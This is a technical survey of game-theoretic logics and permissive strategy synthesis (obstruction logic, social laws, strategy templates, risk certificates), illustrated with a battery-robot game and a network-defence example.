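$$\varphi ::= \top\mid p\mid\neg\varphi\mid\varphi\wedge\varphi\mid\langle\dagger n\rangle X\varphi\mid\langle\dagger n\rangle(\varphi\,U\,\varphi)\mid\langle\dagger n\rangle(\varphi\,R\,\varphi).$$

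The release formula $\varphi\,R\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ stays true up to and including a moment when $\varphi$ is true, or forever if that moment never comes. $G\varphi$ abbreviates $\bot\,R\,\varphi$, where $\bot$ is always false. If $out(s,D)$ contains the paths from $s$ that never use a disabled edge, the clause for the demon's operator is

$$s\models\langle\dagger n\rangle\psi\quad\text{if for some } n\text{-strategy } D,\quad \pi\models\psi\;\text{ for every }\pi\in out(s,D).$$

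#### A worked example

Take the transition system of the battery game, without its players, and give the edges these costs:

| From | To High | To Low | To Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 1 | no edge |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat | no edge | no edge | 1 |

The evaluation of $\langle\dagger n\rangle G\,\neg flat$ starts with {High, Low} and shrinks this set as ATL does for "always", but with a new test. A state stays in the set if it has an edge into the set and its edges out of the set cost at most $n$ in total.

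With budget 1, the first round removes Low because disabling its edge to Flat costs 2. The second round keeps High because the demon can disable the edge from High to Low at a cost of 1.

| Budget | States where the formula is true | Edge the demon has to disable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | |
| 1 | High | High to Low |
| 2 or more | High and Low | Low to Flat |

The larger budget gives the traveller more freedom. With budget 1, the demon has to keep the battery at High forever, but with budget 2 it can wait until the battery is low and then disable only the edge to Flat.

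As in ATL, an inner operator calls for a new choice of strategy. For example, the formula $\langle\dagger 1\rangle G\,\langle\dagger 2\rangle F\,low$ is true at High, even though the outer operator's strategy keeps the battery away from Low.

#### Model checking

Catta and colleagues prove that memoryless strategies are enough and that model checking is complete for polynomial time. Their translation into ATL turns each set of edges that the demon can disable within its cost limit into a state, which can make the structure exponentially larger. The direct algorithm avoids this growth because, to keep the play inside a set of states, the demon must disable exactly the edges that leave the set, so the algorithm only has to add up their costs.

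#### Defending a network

In the main application, the traveller is an attacker and each edge is a step of an attack. The defender can make a step fail by briefly reconfiguring part of the system, and the cost of an edge represents the resulting disruption. In an example with six states, the defender wants to be able to identify any attacker who gains root privilege, that is, full control of a server:

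$$\langle\dagger n\rangle G\,(root\to\langle\dagger n\rangle F\,identified).$$

Catta and colleagues show that this is true at the initial state with budget 3 and false with any smaller budget. The result depends on the attacker always moving on. Catta and colleagues assume that an attacker who tries a disabled step stays in the same state, but in their graph only the last state, where the defender has already identified the attacker, has an edge to itself. If an attacker with root privilege could wait, the defender might never identify them. A second objective, that the attacker does not gain root privilege before being identified, doesn't have this problem, because an attacker who waits without root privilege does not violate it.

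### Who picks from the remaining moves

After every history $h$, the demon leaves open a nonempty set of edges, $R(last(h))\setminus D(h)$. These sets therefore define a nondeterministic strategy in a game whose actions are the edges, except that the traveller, not the demon, picks from each set.

Who restricts the moves makes no difference to the truth of any formula of obstruction logic, because the operator $\langle\dagger n\rangle$ requires all outcomes to satisfy $\psi$, and the outcomes depend only on which moves remain. One could equally read the formula as describing a single player who restricts their own moves within the budget.

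The two readings can differ when a formula is about what the owner of the strategy can still achieve within it. Suppose both edges remain open at High. A player who set this restriction for themselves can still ensure that the battery is low next by choosing the edge to Low, so in SL≺ they can force $X\,low$ within the strategy. The demon can't force it without disabling the edge from High to itself, because the traveller may stay at High. If only one move remains at every step, the two readings give the same result here too.

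The budget is also why the demon needs sets of moves. Earlier, we replaced a nondeterministic strategy with a deterministic selection that guarantees at least as much. Such a selection may exceed the demon's budget, because leaving a single edge means disabling all the others. With budget 0 the demon can disable nothing, so $\langle\dagger 0\rangle$ means the same as the path quantifier A. If the budget is large enough to leave any single edge, the operator means the same as E. In the battery example this requires a budget of 3. At Low, $\langle\dagger 3\rangle G\,low$ is true, as is $E\,G\,low$, but $\langle\dagger 2\rangle G\,low$ is false.

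A demon can also make finer distinctions than the robot. It can disable the edge from Low to Flat and keep the edge from Low to itself, whereas the robot can only permit or forbid work, which may lead to either state. To give the demon exactly the robot's options, we can use the earlier version of the game, in which the weather chooses at the vertex Busy. If the weather's edges cost more than the budget and the robot's edges fit within it, the demon must prevent the move from Low to Busy, as the cautious strategy does.

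### More agents, time and probability

In *Obstruction Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (2024), one demon changes the model while the other agents act as in an ordinary multi-agent system. Coalition obstruction logic, a further extension from 2025, covers coalitions of demons.

*A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (Cortes, Leneutre and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to obstruction logic. An edge may be usable only at certain times, and formulas can include time bounds, such as keeping an attacker out for at least ten minutes. Model checking is PSPACE-complete, as it is for TCTL, the timed version of CTL, which has no demon.

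Leneutre, Malvone and Ortiz (2025), in *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic*, give each edge a probability. Their operator requires an $n$-strategy such that

$$Pr(\{\pi\in out(s,D)\mid\pi\models\psi\})\bowtie k,$$

where $\bowtie$ is one of $<$, $\leq$, $>$ and $\geq$. The definition uses the original probabilities and doesn't redistribute the probability of disabled edges. Suppose the battery goes from Low to High with probability 0.5, to Low with 0.3 and to Flat with 0.2. If the demon disables the edge to Flat, the probability of $X\,flat$ falls to 0, but that of $X\,\neg flat$ stays at 0.8. Disabling edges therefore never helps to satisfy a formula with $\geq$. A defender should instead require that the probability of harm be at most $k$.

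Leneutre and colleagues state that model checking takes polynomial time. For $\leq$, unless P = NP, this can hold only if the costs are small numbers. The demon has to choose edges that remove enough probability without exceeding the budget. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers can be large. Plain obstruction logic avoids this problem because the demon has to disable every bad edge.

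### Permanent changes to the graph

Obstruction logic grew out of van Benthem's sabotage game, the earlier example with a runner and a blocker. The blocker, unlike the demon, can permanently remove an edge anywhere in the graph. Deciding whether the runner can reach a given position is PSPACE-hard.

*On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) combines such permanent changes with budgets and temporal goals. In Strategic Deconstruction Logic, a demon deletes edges anywhere in the graph, up to a given cost per step. In Strategic Construction Logic, an angel adds edges. Strategic Update Logic includes both the demon and the angel, who can cooperate or compete.

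With permanent changes, the demon can prepare for later. Write $\langle cut\;n\rangle$ for the operator of Strategic Deconstruction Logic, and take

$$\langle cut\;2\rangle F\,\langle cut\;0\rangle G\,low$$

at High, with the same costs as before. The demon first deletes the edge from Low to Flat. If the traveller stays at High, the demon deletes the edge from High to itself, so the traveller must go to Low. There the demon deletes the edge back to High. The only edge left at Low leads to Low, so the battery stays low without further intervention and the formula is true. The corresponding obstruction formula, $\langle\dagger 2\rangle F\,\langle\dagger 0\rangle G\,low$, is false. All edges are back by the time one evaluates the inner formula, and no larger budget for the outer operator would change this.

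An angel can create an option but can't make the traveller use it. In one example, a user who enters a wrong password gets stuck in an error state. The angel can add an edge back to the login so that the user always has a way out, but the user may still stay. In another example, the user is in an administrative module and can't leave it. Neither the angel nor the demon can force the user out alone, but together they can. The angel adds an exit, and then the demon deletes the edge that lets the user stay.

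Permanent changes make model checking harder.

| Logic | Changes | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction logic | edges disabled for one step | complete for polynomial time |
| Strategic Deconstruction Logic | edges deleted for good | complete for polynomial space |
| Strategic Construction Logic | edges added for good | complete for polynomial space |
| Strategic Update Logic | both | in exponential space |

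The lower bound for deletion comes from quantified Boolean formulas, in which "there is" and "for all" range over truth values. For each variable, the graph has one edge to a state for "true" and one to a state for "false". The demon sets the variable by deleting one of these edges. The deletion is permanent, so the graph still records the value when later parts of the formula are evaluated. The value would be lost if the edges came back after each step.

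Polynomial space is also enough, because a graph that only loses edges can change only as many times as it has edges. Each branch of the game therefore has polynomial length, and an algorithm can explore the branches one at a time. If one player adds edges and another deletes them, a play can pass through exponentially many graphs. Running the ATL algorithm on a game structure whose states are pairs of a graph and a position improves the bound for this case to exponential time. The structure is exponentially large, but the algorithm takes time polynomial in the structure's size.

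### Social laws

A social law restricts all the players of a game. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied how to design such laws before a system runs, and van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007) formulated the problem in ATL. In their version, the designer specifies the states at which each action is forbidden, and the objective is an ATL formula. Every player must keep at least one action at every state, so a law amounts to one memoryless nondeterministic strategy per player. The objective must be true in the structure that remains when everyone complies. The restriction also applies to operators inside the formula, much as it does when a player commits to their own strategy.

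| Problem | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does a given law achieve the objective? | polynomial time |
| Feasibility | Does any law achieve it? | NP-complete |
| Synthesis | Which law achieves it, if any does? | at least as hard as feasibility |

Effectiveness is ordinary ATL model checking on the restricted structure. For feasibility, one can guess a law and check it.

In the battery game, suppose the objective at High is

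$$\langle\langle\emptyset\rangle\rangle G\,\neg flat\;\wedge\;\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle F\,low,$$

which means that the battery never goes flat and the robot can still reach Low. Forbidding work in every state achieves only the first part. Forbidding work at Low achieves both, and so does forbidding harsh weather at Low, if the designer can control the weather. Each of these two laws forbids one action at one state, and dropping that prohibition makes the game unsafe again. So there is no single least restrictive law, even though the robot on its own has a most permissive safe strategy.

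Like a commitment, a law that restricts one player can increase what another can do. If a law forbids harsh weather at Low, the robot can safely work all the time. The shrinking computation for safety depends on restrictions never adding possibilities, so it does not solve the general problem.

#### Conditions and conflicts

Galimullin and Kuijer's *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (2024) lets a law permit an action exactly where an ATL formula is true. For example, the robot may work only where $\neg\langle\langle robot,weather\rangle\rangle X\,flat$ is true, meaning the battery can't be flat in the next state. This forbids work at Low and permits it at High without naming either state.

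Model checking for Galimullin and Kuijer's logic is P-complete. Synthesis is NP-complete, even when the objective involves several unknown laws. The difficult part of the proof is showing that a short law exists whenever any law does. They do this by proving that polynomial-size formulas can distinguish any two states that differ in a relevant way.

Their logic can also combine laws. The product of two laws permits the actions that both permit. If this would leave a player no action at a state, the product permits that player every action there. Suppose one law permits only rest at Low and another permits only work. The product then permits both, so the battery can go flat, although the first law alone would prevent it. A designer who combines laws therefore has to check the result again.

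#### Laws that depend on the history

A law in the sense of van der Hoek and colleagues depends only on the current state, while a dynamic norm can also depend on what happened before. *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) studies how to synthesise and revise dynamic norms. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025) gives the example of a crossing with two cars, where a norm works like a traffic light and forbids each car to go in every second step. A law that depends only on the cars' positions could not do this, because it would forbid the same moves for as long as both cars waited.

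They also give each prohibition a cost, which can represent the effort of enforcing it or the loss to those who comply. If all actions have the same cost, the lowest-cost norm forbids as few actions as possible, and they call it "maximally permissive". This notion depends on the number of forbidden actions, so it differs from those based on refinement or behaviour inclusion.

The cost of a norm can be measured by the highest cost of any step or by the average cost per step. A short lockdown in a pandemic, for instance, has a high cost while it lasts but a low long-run average. The objectives are formulas of ATL with strategy contexts. Finding a norm that keeps the cost of every step below a given limit takes $(h+1)$-fold exponential time for an existential formula with $h$ quantifier alternations, and $(h+2)$-fold exponential time for a universal one. These time bounds are the same as for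 finding a norm without regard to cost.

A finite-memory norm with the lowest average cost may not exist, because in some cases adding memory always lowers the average a little further, as with penalties for blocked moves. For a restricted class of objectives, one can still find a norm whose average cost is arbitrarily close to the optimum.

#### The least restrictive law

Designers may also want to change existing rules as little as possible. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge argue in *Conservative Social Laws* that people are more likely to accept a law that stays close to the status quo.

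Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, show that finding the smallest law is NP-hard even when everyone acts only once. In their example, three factories must each dump waste into a river on one day of a three-day cycle, and the fish die if all three choose the same day. Assigning each factory its own day forbids six actions, but it is enough to forbid three, namely factory $a$ dumping on day 1, $b$ on day 2 and $c$ on day 3. The fish then survive whichever of its two permitted days each factory chooses.

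In a one-shot game, a law prevents all bad outcomes exactly when it forbids at least one action in each of them. Finding the smallest such law is therefore the hitting set problem, which asks for the smallest set that shares an element with each of several given sets. A simple and efficient approximation algorithm repeatedly picks a bad outcome that is still possible and forbids every action in it. With $k$ players, the resulting law forbids at most $k$ times as many actions as necessary, because any effective law must forbid at least one action in each of the outcomes picked. This law may leave a player with no action. To avoid this, one can start from a law that works and leaves everyone an action, then only remove prohibitions.

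Shi and Naumov also consider a weaker requirement. A law is gap-free if, whenever a bad outcome occurs, either someone broke the law or someone had a lawful action that would have prevented the outcome as long as the others complied. In the river example, forbidding $a$ from dumping on day 1 is enough. If $b$ or $c$ dumps on day 1, the three can't all lawfully choose the same day. The fish may still die on day 2 or 3, but then both $b$ and $c$ could have prevented it. Finding the smallest gap-free law is NP-hard too.

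## Strategy templates and the conditions that sets of actions cannot state

A robot that must keep returning to Low may rest at High any finite number of times before each return. As earlier examples showed, no nondeterministic strategy permits exactly this, because every such strategy either limits the number of rests or allows the robot to rest forever. This is also why games with objectives beyond safety usually have no most permissive winning strategy.

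In *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck add conditions on how often a player takes a move. Their games are turn-based and played on a finite graph. A strategy template consists of a set $S$ of unsafe moves, a set $D$ of co-live moves and a family $\mathcal{H}$ of sets of moves called live-groups.

| Part | What the player must do | Formula |
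|---|---|---|
| Unsafe move $e$ | never take it | $G\,\neg e$ |
| Co-live move $e$ | take it only finitely often | $F G\,\neg e$ |
| Live-group $H$ | take some move in $H$ infinitely often if the play is infinitely often at a vertex where one of them starts | $G F\,src(H)\to G F\,H$ |

A move $e$ from $u$ to $v$ stands for the formula $u\wedge X\,v$, and $H$ is true whenever the play takes one of the moves in the group. A strategy follows the template if all its plays satisfy the conjunction of these formulas. The template is winning if every strategy that follows it wins from every vertex in the winning region.

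### The template for returning to Low

Take the turn-based battery game, in which working at Low leads to the vertex Busy and the weather then chooses between Low and Flat. The objective is never to reach Flat and to reach Low infinitely often. The algorithm first computes the winning region, {High, Low}, and marks the move from Low to Busy as unsafe because it leaves the region. It then works backwards from Low. The robot can force Low from High, so the moves from High to Low form a live-group. Here the group has only one member. There are no co-live moves, and the template is

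$$G(low\to\neg X\,busy)\;\wedge\;\big(G F\,high\to G F(high\wedge X\,low)\big).$$

All the strategies below rest at Low. They differ in what they do at High.

| Strategy at High | Follows the template |
|---|---|
| work at once | yes |
| rest a million times on each arrival, then work | yes |
| rest $n$ times on the $n$th arrival, then work | yes |
| always rest | no |
| permit both actions every time (the cautious strategy) | no, because it allows the robot to rest forever |

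Anand, Nayak and Schmuck consider only deterministic strategies, but their definition also makes sense for nondeterministic ones such as the cautious strategy. For plays that start at High or Low, this template admits exactly the winning strategies.

Other templates exclude some winning strategies. Suppose player 0 must visit vertex $d$ infinitely often and can go from $a$ either to $d$ or to $b$. At $b$ the opponent sends the play to $d$ or back to $a$. The live-group contains the move from $a$ to $d$. Player 0 can also win by trying $b$ first and going directly to $d$ only after the opponent has sent the play back. But if the opponent always moves to $d$, player 0 never takes the move in the live-group, so this strategy does not follow the template. The templates are guaranteed to capture every winning strategy only for safety objectives.

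An earlier method by Klein, Baier and Klüppelholz does capture them all. According to *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024), it specifies the permitted choices after each history and adds a fairness condition on how the controller picks among them. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck say these templates take longer to compute and lose more solutions when combined, but they could not test this because no implementation was available.

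Templates are also useful when an action is temporarily unavailable. Suppose the robot follows the strategy that permits at most one rest before it must work. If work is unavailable on the second day, the robot has no permitted action left. Under the template, it can keep resting until work becomes available, and it still reaches Low infinitely often if work is available infinitely often while the battery is high.

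### Combining templates and resolving conflicts

One can combine the templates for two objectives by taking the union of their unsafe moves, the union of their co-live moves and the union of their families of live-groups. A strategy follows the combined template exactly when it follows both original templates. An engineer who adds an objective therefore only has to solve the game for that objective.

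The combined template is useful if it is conflict-free, which requires two things:

- every vertex has a move that is neither unsafe nor co-live;
- every vertex where a live-group has moves has at least one move in that group that is neither unsafe nor co-live.

A strategy that follows the template is then easy to find. One such strategy avoids all unsafe and co-live moves and, at each vertex, takes the remaining moves in turn. In the battery game, it produces the play High, High, Low, High, High, Low, and so on.

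Templates for single objectives are always conflict-free, but combinations may not be. Adding the objective $F G\,high$, which means that the battery eventually stays high, creates a conflict at High. Its template makes the move from High to Low co-live, but the live-group for "Low again and again" contains only that move. The algorithm then requires the play to visit High only finitely often and recomputes the templates. Every play in {High, Low} visits High infinitely often, so the algorithm returns an empty winning region. This answer is correct here because the two objectives contradict each other.

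A conflict can also arise between compatible objectives. In Anand, Nayak and Schmuck's version of parity games, the largest priority that occurs infinitely often decides the winner. If High has priority 0, Low has priority 2, and Busy and Flat have priority 1, the robot wins exactly when the battery never goes flat. Because the robot can keep returning to priority 2, the algorithm again creates a live-group with the move from High to Low. Adding $F G\,high$ then causes the same conflict, and the algorithm again finds no winning vertex, although a robot that always rests at High achieves both objectives. If only Flat had priority 1 and all other vertices had 0, the objective would be the same, but there would be no live-group and no conflict. The 2023 paper has a similar example with six vertices, in which the algorithm returns the empty set although player 0 can win from every vertex.

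The method gives up completeness for speed. For $k$ parity objectives on $n$ vertices, it takes $O(k n^{2d+3})$ time, where $d$ depends on the objective with the most priorities. GenZiel, the complete algorithm by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, has a time bound whose exponent grows with each added objective.

### The experiment on 1,400 games

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck implemented the method in a tool called PeSTel and compared it with GenZiel and three solvers that combine GenZiel with faster, incomplete methods. They used games from an annual competition for synthesis tools. In one set of 200 games, they split each game's original objective into several parity objectives. In another set of more than 1,400, they added random parity objectives to the original one.

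| Games | Objectives given | Mean time, PeSTel | Mean time, GenZiel | PeSTel faster in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with split objectives | all at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
| 1,400 with random objectives | all at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| 1,400 with random objectives | one at a time | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

When all objectives arrive at once, PeSTel is faster than GenZiel in most games but has a higher mean running time, because it takes very long on a few. The winning region is empty in these few games, which GenZiel detects early and PeSTel detects only after solving most of the objectives separately. When objectives arrive one at a time, PeSTel reuses its earlier templates, while GenZiel starts again each time.

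The paper reports that PeSTel found the complete winning region in all 1,400 games, although its results also list one game that exceeded the ten-second limit when all objectives were given at once and two that did when they were given one at a time. So in the games it finished, PeSTel missed no part of a winning region because of false conflicts. Since the added objectives were random, this is little evidence of how often a real project's requirements would cause such conflicts.

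Another test made randomly chosen moves unavailable in more than 200 parity games. Most games had no conflict even when 30% of the moves were unavailable, and in the others the conflicts affected only a few vertices.

*Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to energy games, where a player must never run out of a resource, and to games about long-run average payoffs. These templates can be combined with the earlier ones.

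### Concurrent games and randomised strategies

When players move at the same time, a player may have to randomise to win. In *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, Anand and colleagues therefore replace conditions on how often a player takes an action with conditions on the probability of taking it. Strategies that follow a template are now guaranteed to win with probability 1 rather than on every play.

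An unsafe action must always have probability 0. For a co-live action, the probabilities with which the player chooses it over the course of a play must have a finite sum. For live actions, the sum must be infinite. In the concurrent battery game, work at Low is unsafe and work at High is live. Suppose the robot works with the following probability when it makes its $n$th decision at High:

| Probability of work | Sum over all $n$ | Consequence |
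|---|---|---|
| $1/2$ | infinite | it works infinitely often with probability 1 |
| $1/(n+1)$ | infinite | it works infinitely often with probability 1 |
| $1/2^n$ | 1 | it works only finitely often with probability 1 |

The probability of a live action may thus approach 0, but only slowly. If the probability is $1/(n+1)$ at the $n$th decision, the chance of resting at all of the first $N$ decisions is $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{N}{N+1}=\frac{1}{N+1}$, which tends to 0 as $N$ grows.

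#### Two robots on a grid

The earlier game, in which a controlled robot must reach a green cell without the other robot, has four states:

| State | Position of the robots | Live sets of actions |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | in opposite white corners | {clockwise} and {anticlockwise} |
| $S_1$ | together in a green cell | no restriction |
| $S_2$ | together in a white cell | {clockwise} and {anticlockwise} |
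| $S_e$ | controlled robot in green, other in white | no restriction |

At $S_0$ and $S_2$, one direction leads to $S_e$ if the other robot goes clockwise, and the opposite direction does if it goes anticlockwise. The controlled robot doesn't know which the other will choose, so it needs a positive probability for both. The template therefore contains one set of helpful actions for each action of the opponent, and the smallest probability among these sets is what counts. Let $H(s)$ be the family of live sets at $s$, $U$ a group of states and $\pi(h)(\gamma)$ the probability that strategy $\pi$ chooses an action in $\gamma$ after $h$. If a play $s_0 s_1 s_2\dots$ visits $U$ infinitely often, it must satisfy

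$$\sum_{i\,:\,s_i\in U}\;\min_{\gamma\in H(s_i)}\pi(s_0\dots s_i)(\gamma)=\infty.$$

A robot that goes clockwise with probability 0.99 meets this condition, since each visit to $S_0$ or $S_2$ adds 0.01, but a robot that always goes clockwise does not. The template puts $S_0$ and $S_2$ in the same group, so a robot that keeps visiting both does not have to randomise at both.

The robot can also stay at $S_e$. Suppose a further objective is to visit $S_0$ only finitely often. The robot then has to reach $S_e$ and eventually stay there, so both directions become co-live at $S_e$. This does not conflict with the first objective because the robot can still stay.

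#### Adding objectives

To test their tool, ConSTel, Anand and colleagues converted 171 turn-based games into concurrent ones by merging each move of one player with the other's reply. They note that the new games don't preserve the original interaction. ConSTel was often orders of magnitude slower on the new games than PeSTel was on the corresponding turn-based games.

They then chose four of the games, with 26 to 55 states, and added one, two or three random objectives to an existing one. Each objective was defined by a set containing between 10% and 90% of the states, and they took 100 samples for each combination of set size and number of added objectives. When the existing objective and a single new one each required infinitely many visits to a set of states, at most 36% of the samples produced a conflict. Conflicts were more frequent with more objectives. They were also more frequent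 when an objective required the play to stay in a set from some point on, because the template for such an objective includes co-live actions. This experiment counted conflicts between templates, whereas the 2023 experiment counted lost winning states, so the two results are not directly comparable.

#### Adapting during play

A robot can also change its probabilities during play while still following the template. Anand and colleagues simulated the grid 10,000 times for each of several opponents that chose clockwise with a fixed probability. A robot that always tossed a fair coin needed about three steps to reach $S_e$. A second robot started with a fair coin but shifted its probabilities towards the direction that its observations favoured. It was noticeably faster than the first against predictable opponents.

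If the opponent goes clockwise with probability 0.9, a robot that picks its direction with a fair coin succeeds on a single attempt with probability 0.5, while one that picks the better direction with probability 0.95 succeeds with probability $0.95\cdot 0.9+0.05\cdot 0.1=0.86$. If the opponent later changes its habits, the second robot may need longer, but it still reaches $S_e$ with probability 1 because it never rules out the other direction.

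### Certificates for an acceptable risk

Some games include chance moves as well as an opponent's moves. Phalakarn and colleagues compute templates for such games by replacing each chance move with a few moves by the two players. Their templates describe only strategies that win with probability 1. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) allows a lower threshold $\lambda$ on the probability of winning, such as 0.75.

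In one example, a robot starts at one of two locations with equal probability and has to reach a factory. At either location it can take a safe path or a risky one, on which it gets stuck permanently with probability 0.5. At the factory it must maintain the machines infinitely often, and it may enter a radiation area only finitely often. A template can express the factory requirements by marking maintenance as live and visits to the radiation area as co-live. But it cannot limit the total risk on the way there, because the risk the robot may take at one location depends on the risk it takes at the other.

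A certificate divides the risk between the states by giving each state $s$ a number $x(s)$ between 0 and 1 that bounds the probability of failure from there. The number is at most $1-\lambda$ at the start and exactly 1 where the robot is stuck. The expected value of $x$ must not increase at the opponent's states, whatever the opponent does, and the robot must choose its probabilities so that it doesn't increase at its own states either. If $x=0.25$ at both locations and 0 at the factory, the robot may take the risky path with any probability $p$ up to 0.5, because the condition is $0.25\geq 0.5\,p$. It can choose $p$ separately at each location.

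Baier and colleagues measure permissiveness one state at a time. A certificate is $\varepsilon$-permissive at $s$ if every available action $a$ satisfies

$$x(s)\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}[x(s')\mid s,a]-(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The value 1 means that the robot may choose any action with any probability.

| $x$ at a location | Highest probability of the risky path | Largest $\varepsilon$ |
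|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The measure depends on how far the riskiest action exceeds the state's allowance, not on how many choices remain. For example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 in the first row even though the robot must take the safe path. To find a permissive certificate, Baier and colleagues maximise the sum of $\varepsilon$ over the robot's states. This sum doesn't determine how to divide the risk between the two locations, because giving each 0.25 yields the same total as giving one 0.5 and the other 0. But one can restrict the sum to the states where flexibility matters most.

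The approach was tested with a robot and a human on a grid. At every step, each of the robot's actions received a random wear value between 1 and 10, and the robot chose its action probabilities to minimise wear as far as the certificate and the template allowed. In 2,000 runs of 1,000 steps, wear was 40% lower than with a fixed strategy, while both guaranteed the same probability of success, about 0.86. Lower thresholds reduced wear further. The probability of success is guaranteed against an opponent, but the reduction in wear is not, because the human moved at random in these runs.

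### Templates and strategy logics

Templates are data structures for solving games. Their formulas describe plays and contain no strategy variables or quantifiers over strategies. A template can describe infinitely many winning strategies, but it cannot express that a strategy exists, that one strategy refines another, or that a player could still force some outcome within a strategy. The overview of template research by Baier and colleagues covers concurrent, stochastic and energy games and mentions no logic whose strategy variables stand for templates.

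SL≺ can express that a strategy $x$ follows a template $\Psi$, since $\Psi$ is a temporal formula: $(robot,x)\,A\,\Psi$. But $x$ is then a single nondeterministic strategy, which again has to limit how long the robot can rest. One could instead keep the cautious strategy and treat the live-group as an assumption about how the robot uses its freedom:

$$(robot,x)\,A\big((G F\,high\to G F(high\wedge X\,low))\to G F\,low\big).$$

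This formula is true at High when $x$ is the cautious strategy, with no limit on the number of rests. It is also true when $x$ always rests, because the only outcome then violates the assumption. Always resting refines the cautious strategy, so a player could narrow a good strategy to one that never reaches Low, and the formula would still be true. The template excludes always resting because it requires the robot to work infinitely often, while the formula only assumes that it will.
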